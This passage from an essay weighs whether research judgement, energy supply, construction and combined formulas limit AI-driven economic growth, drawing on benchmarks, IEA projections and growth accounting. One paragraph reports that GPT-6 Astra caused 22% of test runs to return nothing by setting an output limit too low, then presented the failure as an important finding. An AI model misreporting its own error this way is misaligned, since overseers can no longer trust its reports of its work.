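Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first and AI to find ways around many of them later. He thinks AI could speed up biology and medicine tenfold, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years. He imagines this coming from millions of AI systems, each cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even this optimistic forecast therefore implies that returns to extra thinking diminish steeply.

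His case for a speed-up of up to tenfold rests partly on discoveries that could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), though sceptical overall, makes a similar point. Useful findings go unused because nobody can read the whole scientific literature, and a machine that could might notice that a failed drug for one illness would treat another. The essay's main objection is that energy and data will limit AI. The power plants and factories it needs are slow to build, and machines can't learn what nobody has recorded, such as physical properties that don't show up in video.

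Vinding uses chess to suggest that people may already be close to the ceiling in some activities. Beginners have a rating of around 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and the best possible program might reach about 3,600, so the best human player is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But chess has fixed rules and a best move in every position, and nobody knows whether drug design has a similar ceiling.

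Drug development also shows how intelligence can help even when testing is slow. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, and one in ten tested drugs works. AI that designed drugs instantly would only shorten the process from ten years to eight. AI that chose better candidates, so that two in ten worked, would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials. The returns to intelligence therefore depend heavily on whether careful thought can reduce the number of experiments needed.

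### Can better thinking replace experiments?

AI research can help show whether intelligence is the main limit on progress, because companies can spend money on either researchers or compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily one can replace the other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, many more AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips, and software might improve explosively. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

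In their baseline model, firms choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, so

% change in compute per researcher ≈ σ × % change in (wages ÷ price of compute)

for small changes. They estimated a σ of 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, firms would use 2^2.58, or about six times, as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, researchers and compute replace each other easily.

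Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers often need to test ideas at close to the scale of the best current models. Those models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen, so an experiment at that scale now costs more relative to wages, even though each computation is much cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

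Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute that firms used to train models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a firm can run never changes, so the data can hardly show firms replacing experiments with researchers. The higher estimate has a different weakness. Firms may have bought more compute mainly because larger models worked better, which would look like substitution in the baseline model. The headcounts also include people who don't do research.

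Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured more directly how far judgement can replace experiments. They wrote eight new research problems in areas such as choosing training data for language models. The AI system under test wrote no code. It described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reported the result before the system chose the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same rules, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

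If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and the AI system needs 10, the system is twice as efficient. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's. This is good evidence that better choices can replace some computing, at least on problems small enough for one chip.

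Since December 2025, the research efficiency of the best systems has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A likely reason is that scores rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a system that reaches the expert's score in half the time gains little from the remaining hours. Fast growth in research efficiency may therefore produce much slower growth in research results.

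A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The latest models closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

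None of the 540 AI submissions examined contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so this is weak evidence of a limitation specific to AI. About 72% of the human submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned a known method and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for either people or AI to invent something and make it work.

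Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which raised the model's estimate of the probability that better research judgement alone would make AI progress feed on itself from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency grows as fast in research on thousands of chips as it does on one.

### Where answers are easy to check

The problems in TasteVal were easy to score, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much that helped the AI by hiding its score on four of the eight problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. But efficiency fell by about half in both systems, which suggests that much of their skill depends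 on feedback about how well they are doing.

Mathematics has this advantage in an extreme form. Few people could quickly find the factors of 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Checking a step in a proof is also usually much easier than thinking of it. So a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, and its developers can reward correct answers in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems with answers that a program can check, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

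Skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee equal skill elsewhere. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on an index of benchmark results from Epoch AI, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two fields is small compared with the gap between mathematics and work without a clear answer.

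Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best systems met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. If it had made an equally basic mistake in a proof, checking the proof would have exposed it at once.

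In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Epoch is one small organisation and grades by its own taste, but it has a reason to be fair because it would gain from automating its work. It already uses AI to make basic charts.

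Other researchers have tested AI models' judgement about research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and counted how often they chose the one that experienced researchers preferred. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to sort management research ideas into four levels of quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results.

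| Task | How graders judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | One correct answer | 98% |
| TasteVal, score visible | Automatic score | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | Standards for employees | Best model 82%, no task passed |
| Choosing between safety proposals | Agreement with researchers | 60%; people about 77%, guessing 50% |
| Sorting management research ideas | Level of publication | 31%; guessing 25% |
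| Two unpublished AI papers | Judgement of the original authors | Both rejected |

The last three results may make the models look worse than they are. Researchers' preferences and journals' decisions are imperfect guides to which ideas are good. The 77% for people is also inflated, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements first and Baig and colleagues kept only the choices they felt strongly about. Researchers may be hard to please when someone gives a different answer to the question in their own paper. But the agents in that test did all the engineering without help and still made no substantial progress on either question, and a second model failed in the same way.

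The gap may shrink faster than these results suggest. Epoch's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, though the two tests may not be strictly comparable. Gong and colleagues also found that models judged research ideas much better after training on journals' past decisions. Judgement therefore seems at least partly learnable wherever people have recorded enough of it. It is harder to learn when results take years to arrive, as with a new drug or a change in the law, because there are few to learn from.

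So far AI seems to have sped up research moderately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If AI already did its share of the work almost instantly, a speed-up of 1.9 would mean that the remaining steps used to take about half the time. Faster or cheaper AI would then add little until it could do those steps too.

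## Can energy supply and construction keep pace with AI?

AI can take over those remaining steps only if there are enough chips to run it, buildings to hold the chips and electricity to power them. A company can copy a program in seconds, but building a new power line can take years. Energy and construction could therefore become the weak links that limit growth.

### How much electricity AI uses

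Data centres, which run AI and the rest of the internet, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17%, while use in AI-focused centres rose by 50%. All data centres still accounted for only about 0.3% of the energy people used in 2025, or perhaps 0.7% counting the heat that power stations waste.

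The IEA projected in April 2025 that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. It raised the figure to 950 TWh a year later and to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, which Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) summarises. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest 75% more in 2026, yet the projection for 2030 has risen by only 6%. The IEA attributes this to shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections, which limit how fast companies can build.

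Greater efficiency hasn't reduced AI's total energy use. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people now also ask AI to make videos and work through long tasks on its own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. This looks like a large rebound effect.

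The world as a whole could easily supply 1,000 TWh. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports IEA forecasts that world electricity use will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, about 1,050 TWh a year. Data centres would account for only about a tenth of that growth.

### Grids, permits and voters

The shortage of electricity is local. AI companies lack "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time", says Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data centres than the local grids can support. Worldwide, projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants, batteries and large consumers, are waiting for a grid connection.

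Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which only $0.4 billion (about 5%) pays for new power infrastructure. Running it at full power for a year would use about 1.75 TWh, which would cost $175 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. But the other $7.8 billion of investment earns nothing until the power arrives, which is a small-scale example of the cost-share puzzle.

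Companies can therefore afford to pay far more for electricity, and many in the United States plan to generate their own from natural gas. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply generated this way needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so turbines are scarce too. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

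Local voters can also block data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that organisers who knocked on doors in Florida heard mostly about utility bills. Opponents also worry about water and air pollution. The magazine overstates the measures by describing them as bans or halts, since some last only 180 days and the most common kind caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. However, a 25-megawatt cap does rule out a 200-megawatt AI campus.

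These local rules have barely slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. A developer who loses a vote can usually build in the next county, but statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing data-centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, and Texas has roughly a quarter of the US capacity due to open by 2030.

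### What the investment has done for output

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of American data centres by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than the country spent on any of its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

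The projection is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If 183 gigawatts of data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 1,600 TWh, well above the 1,000 TWh the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use in 2030. Two more years of building and some idle capacity could explain part of the gap. But the 93 large AI data centres the IEA tracks had a capacity of only 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and will have about 50 gigawatts once complete, so the $10.3 trillion is better read as what the industry hopes to build.

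Money could run short before electricity does. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest spenders to invest over $800 billion in 2026, more cash than their operations bring in, so they increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors. To earn 10% a year on $10.3 trillion, the owners would need about $1 trillion in annual profit, or 3% of today's American GDP, plus the cost of replacing worn-out chips. AI would have to raise incomes a good deal to pay for that.

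So far the boom has raised American output only slightly. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy with and without the extra spending on data centres. By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. In the model, the extra spending raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. The gain in world output must have been larger, because other countries produced the imported equipment.

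Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. This is compatible with Furman's result, though it sounds much larger, because an annualised rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year. In that quarter alone, AI spending raised GDP by less than 0.2%. The Fed economists also counted software and power infrastructure.

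Furman's calculation covers only spending, not any productivity gain from using AI, and he calls the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, agree that the effect on productivity has been small, and they attribute its recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

The AI boom may also be taking resources from other kinds of building. The American economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%. Spending on factories fell by 22%, so any surge in manufacturing from AI has not yet started.

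### Machines that build machines

On one view, that surge would come when AI could do the building work as well as the thinking. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers what would follow if AI could do any human job at a competitive cost. It could also control robots, which could make more robots and the factories and power plants they need. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, doesn't think today's systems are close to this.

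People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no workers for extra factories. If firms could manufacture workers, they could put most of their output into expanding.

Binder estimates the speed from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium. He used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, to calculate how fast all the industries could grow together if everything they made went into making more. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change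 the result.

Binder's estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no new technology. He also argues that weak links, the tasks people still have to do, would not limit growth at first. If people had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument holds only if those people can learn the task.

Physical output may grow much faster than GWP, though. When machines make everything, including more machines, manufactured goods become very cheap, so a hundred times as much steel may add little to GWP. Binder does not convert his result into GDP, so his doubling times aren't comparable to economists' growth forecasts. They are more useful for judging how quickly the physical limits on AI could move.

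Even in his model, energy supply grows slowly at first. Power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment, so it would take about four years to double after human-level AI arrived, while firms were still building the robots and automated factories. The next doubling would take another two years. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double about every two years.

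### How long things take to build

Today's building times are much longer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the main obstacles to building data centres on a scale that runs to six years, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, computer memory and the packaging of advanced chips. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need began in late 2025, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, which shows how slowly chip makers can add capacity.

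| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World energy use, 1964–2024 | 32 years |
| World electricity use, at the growth the IEA forecasts for 2026 | 20 years |
| Yearly production of robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years |
| Data-centre electricity use, as the IEA projects for 2025–2030 | 5 years |
| Electricity generation after human-level AI arrives (Binder) | 4 years, then 2 |
| Output of a fully automated economy, with construction time (Binder) | under 2 years |
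| Yearly production of four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months |

Robots would also take time to build. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They consider a scenario in which robots become good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, while people still run the factories. They think that by the end of 2030 firms could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current reducer production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

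Billions of people do physical work. At 10 million robots a year, replacing a billion of these workers one for one would take a century, so robot factories would have to keep multiplying for a long time before they transformed the economy. Wartime experience shows that such expansion is possible but takes time. Even with government money and a desperate need for rubber in the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

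Some delays come from rules and habits rather than engineering. Tesla started making cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, whereas a comparable factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion without stopping it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. That is plausible over decades, but the November votes suggest that, over a few years, local people burdened by a project can delay it even if it would benefit others.

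Energy supply is already growing faster. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next decade, compared with 5,000 in the last. Much of it will be solar, which produces nothing at night, so electricity supply will grow more slowly than capacity. The IEA forecasts that electricity use will grow by just under 4% a year to 2027, while doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year.

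### Waste heat and the distant limit

However fast people build, energy use can't keep growing forever on one planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The physicist Tom Murphy popularised a calculation that assumes energy use grows 2.3% a year, which multiplies it tenfold every century. The average growth rate since 1964 is slightly lower, at 2.14%.

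Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the general formula. If energy use grows at a rate r, the time it takes to reach a limit is

years left = ln(limit ÷ current use) / r

A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. By one calculation based on this relation, waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water if people used about 22,000 times as much energy as now. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so energy use growing at an annual rate r would reach that level in about 10/r years, or about 435 years at 2.3%.

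Life would become difficult much earlier. Using about 170 times as much energy as today would warm the planet by 2°C, even without feedbacks such as melting ice, and growth of 2.3% a year would reach that level in about 220 years. Solar power avoids most of this problem, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. But all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about 8,600 times current energy use, so solar power would postpone the limit by very little.

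Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI brings these limits much closer. Electricity use in data centres has recently grown by about 15% a year, and at that rate the boiling point is only 67 years away. But this applies 15% growth to all energy use, and data centres account for only about 0.3% of it. If energy use grew by 15% a year in data centres alone, waste heat would reach the limit after about 106 years. The bigger problem is assuming that such growth could last a century. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves expect higher electricity prices and more efficient chips to slow it.

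The usual reply to Murphy's argument is that output can grow without using more energy, since the world already gets more output from each unit of energy every year. If energy use stopped growing and output rose by 2% a year, output per unit of energy would have to increase about 5,500-fold in 435 years. Computing might become that much more efficient, but boiling a litre of water will always take the same heat. Growth could continue only if people spent a growing share of their income on things that need little energy.

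The IEA's estimates for the next decade support the reply. It calculates that extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of that growth would be in office work and in rich countries, where energy use rises slowly with income. But an economy of robots building factories would be different, because it would mostly make machines, materials and power plants. If energy use doubled along with output every two years, it would reach 170 times today's level in about 15 years. In an industrial explosion, people alive today would therefore face a limit that now looks centuries away.

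## Can the drivers be combined in one formula?

An economy of robots would need energy to run the robots and intelligence to direct them, so it is tempting to treat progress as one multiplied by the other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), called the two "the fundamental limiters on human progress" and predicted that both would become abundant in the 2030s. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, had already made much the same claim. Neither man wrote an equation, but the popular version of the idea is one:

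progress = energy × intelligence

### What a product implies

If a formula multiplies energy by intelligence, more of one can make up for less of the other. That may be roughly right for small changes, since a factory can use a little more electricity instead of planning its work more carefully. But the formula also implies that a society with ten times the energy and a tenth of the intelligence would progress just as fast, while a hospital with ten times the electricity and a tenth of the doctors would treat far fewer patients.

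Using the formula to predict the effect of more energy assumes that intelligence stays the same. Altman doesn't expect it to, because he thinks the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres, and that robots will build more robots. Andreessen likewise wants energy and intelligence to feed each other. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman explained why he sees energy as the binding constraint on making chips. If he is right, the bottleneck account fits better than multiplying the drivers, because extra intelligence would add little until more energy arrived.

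The list of factors is also not settled. Altman adds good governance in parentheses. Packy McCormick, of the business newsletter Not Boring, quotes a nuclear entrepreneur who lists energy, intelligence and dexterity, and broadens dexterity to "action". The Faster, Please! article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and his company sells one of his two main factors.

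The best argument for multiplying energy by intelligence comes from the ideas account, because ideas are non-rival. Multiplying them would be standard economics if "intelligence" meant the stock of ideas and "energy" meant everything that people use up or can use in only one place at a time.

But the capacity to think differs from the stock of ideas. On Jones's central figures, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income per person by only about 26%, so the formula would need an exponent of one-third on intelligence.

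The formula has the same problem as White's law, because intelligence and progress have no agreed units. If progress means gross world product (GWP), people can make the formula true by defining intelligence as output per unit of energy. World output has grown fourteenfold in 75 years and energy use sixfold, so intelligence in this sense has risen about 2.3-fold. That figure includes the effects of better insulation and the growth of services, and it leaves out any thinking that didn't raise output.

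### Formulas that are true by definition

A formula that is true by definition can still be useful. The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya split carbon dioxide emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (emissions ÷ energy)

Population, GDP and energy cancel out, so the equation holds in every country and year. For small changes, the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. The table's first row comes from a 2000 report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, the second from its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), and the third from its *Emissions trends and drivers*, which gives the four factors but not their sum.

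| Growth per year | Population | Income per person | Energy per unit of output | Emissions per unit of energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-19th century to 1990s | 1% | 2% | −1% | −0.3% | 1.7% |
| 1970–2004 | 1.6% | 1.8% | −1.2% | −0.2% | 1.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2% | 2.3% | −2.0% | −0.3% | 1.2% |

The identity is useful for checking whether forecasts are consistent. If someone expects GWP to grow by 30% a year and energy use by 4%, they must also expect output per unit of energy to rise by 25% a year, or more than ninefold in a decade. It rose by only about 1.8% in 2025, a good year. The forecast may still be right, but the forecaster has to explain why output per unit of energy would rise so much faster.

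The identity can't show what would happen if one factor changed, because the others might change with it, as Stern explains in his blog post *the global kaya identity* (Stochastic Trend, 2014). If the other factors stay fixed, 1% more income per person brings 1% more emissions. But if richer countries also use less energy per unit of output, emissions rise by less than 1%. Csereklyei and colleagues' comparison of countries fits this, since energy use rose proportionally less than income.

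In 2000 the IPCC warned against treating the four factors as fundamental driving forces or as independent of one another. A later IPCC report nevertheless calls income and population growth the strongest "drivers" of emissions. The word is a convenient way to describe the calculation, but it makes an accounting result sound like a cause.

### The Kardashev scales

Something similar has happened to the scale that Kardashev devised in 1964, when he was estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. He gave the name Type I to a civilisation at about the level of the Earth in his own day, Type II to one that uses all the energy of its star, and Type III to one that uses the energy of its galaxy. Later writers raised Type I to roughly the sunlight that reaches a planet, or 10^16 watts, and Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous index:

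K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so K is about 0.73. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K. If power use grew 2.3% a year, humanity would take about 270 years to reach Type I.

Astronomers find the Kardashev scale useful because a civilisation that uses more power should be easier to detect, but it is a poor measure of progress. *Kardashev's Conundrum (2026)* points out that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that puts the same amount to sophisticated use. Replacing every old engine with one that needs half the fuel would lower a civilisation's rating.

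The scale also depends on assumptions about growth. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) identifies two: that civilisations use ever more energy and that they spread over ever more space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) calls energy use "perhaps the most important driving force" of technological development. The scale relies on this idea but does not test it.

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) describes John Barrow's alternative to Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the smallest objects they can manipulate. Sagan also proposed ranking them by the information they store. The 2026 paper reports Robert Bradbury's view that astronomers should abandon or greatly change Kardashev's scale. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) calls Kardashev's types a crude measure but says no other measure is obviously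 better.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, keeps Kardashev's types and calculates how much computing each could support:

computing capacity = power × share of power used for computing × operations per joule

Since a watt is a joule per second, the result is in operations per second. This is also an identity, but people can measure all three factors separately. At 10^12 operations per joule, 1% of the power humanity uses would support 2 × 10^23 operations per second. Sharma estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 operations per second, so this equals about 20 million brains. A Type I civilisation could run the equivalent of 10 billion brains on the same share of its power, about one per person. He thinks such figures could be 30 to 100 times too high or too low, mainly because nobody knows how to count a brain's operations.

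Sharma presents his scale as a description of capacity, not a forecast. It does show why energy and machine intelligence aren't separate factors. If machines did all the thinking, intelligence would itself be proportional to power, and the popular formula would become

progress = power × (share × operations per joule × power)

Energy would then count twice, and doubling it would quadruple progress. The formula also implies that progress is greatest when half of all energy goes to computing, because if computing takes a share f and other work gets the rest, progress is proportional to f × (1 − f). Data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and few people would want to put half of it into computing ahead of needs such as heating their homes.

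### One input raised a hundredfold

A causal formula has to specify what happens when one input grows much faster than the others. In a CES production function, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines this. Suppose output and two inputs all start at 1, and one input rises to 100.

| Formula | Output if the input has a weight of 50% | Output if it has a weight of 5% | Output if both inputs rise to 100 |
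|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 100 | not applicable | 10,000 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 5.95 | 100 |
| σ = 2 | 30.25 | 2.10 | 100 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 10 | 1.26 | 100 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.05 | 100 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 100 |

With equal weights and σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √100 + 0.5)² = 5.5² = 30.25. With the same weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. In this second case, even an unlimited supply of that one input could at most double output.

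The plain product gives the largest number in the first column, larger even than perfect substitutes, because it assumes increasing returns. Doubling both inputs quadruples output. That assumption needs a justification. A non-rival input would provide one, but electricity and computing time are rival, since two people can't use the same kilowatt-hour or the same second on a chip.

The weights matter as much as the elasticity. An input with a weight of 5%, roughly energy's share of costs in a rich country, adds little even when it is easy to substitute. Because income shares usually shift as quantities change, the weights also depend on the starting point. Chilarescu (2025), in *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth*, explains that economists therefore fix a common starting point before comparing economies with different elasticities. In his model, a higher elasticity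 raises income per person and growth, whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

Coal in 1560 and electricity today may therefore need different weights, even if the elasticity is the same. The table is most useful for checking arguments. Someone who expects abundant energy or intelligence to make everything abundant is assuming a high elasticity, a large weight or increasing returns, and should be able to say which one.

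### Dividing the credit

Historians and economists often ask what share of growth came from energy, ideas or something else. That question has a clear answer if the drivers add together. If a household earns £30,000 from one job and £20,000 from another, the first job provides 60% of its income. If the drivers multiply, there is no clear answer, just as nobody can say what share of a field's area comes from its length.

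The amount of growth credited to energy depends on whether energy use or output per unit of energy is assumed to rise first. Over the past 75 years, energy use rose sixfold and output per unit of energy about 2.3-fold. With world output at the start set to 1, output rose to 14. If energy had risen first, it would have added 5 of the 13-unit gain, and the later improvement in output per unit of energy would have added 8. In the opposite order, energy would have added 11.7.

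| Method | Credit to energy | Credit to output per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy rises first | 38% | 62% |
| Output per unit of energy rises first | 90% | 10% |
| Split the overlap equally | 64% | 36% |
| Compare growth in logarithms | 68% | 32% |

The range is wide because about half the gain would not exist unless both factors had risen. In 2007 the IPCC used the equal split, which it called the refined Laspeyres method, to divide changes in emissions among Kaya's four factors. The equal split and logarithms are both sensible conventions, but neither gives a factor's true share, because no true share exists. For small changes the overlap is tiny and all four methods give nearly the same result, which is why growth accounting works better for one year than for a century.

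Feedback between the factors is a harder problem. Suppose progress is energy times intelligence, and each 1% rise in one factor raises the other by 0.5%. New coalfields then raise energy use by 1%. Intelligence rises by 0.5%, which raises energy use by a further 0.25%, and so on. Eventually energy is up by 1.33%, intelligence by 0.67% and progress by 2%. Someone who looked only at the totals would give intelligence a third of the credit, although the coalfields set off all the growth. If a discovery had raised intelligence by 1% instead, progress would also have risen by 2%, but energy would have been given a third of the credit.

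The drivers have often affected one another. Watt's engine came from better knowledge but led people to burn more coal, so a formula that multiplies the drivers would credit much of the engine's effect to energy. Andreessen lists population, natural resources and technology as the only sources of growth, then calls technology perhaps the only cause, because it made growth in the other two possible. The IPCC describes the start of farming and the industrial revolution as changes in production, institutions and technology that depended on one another, and declines to call any one of them the primary driver.

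A better question is what would have happened without a particular driver. Researchers can answer that with a model or a comparison, as Fernihough and O'Rourke did for cities near coalfields. But the answers for different drivers don't have to add up to 100%. A baker needs both flour and an oven to make bread, so losing either one would cut bread sales by 100%. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti estimate that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 87% lower without new automation, but removing another driver could also have lowered it by more than 13%.

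### Can a whole economy have a production function?

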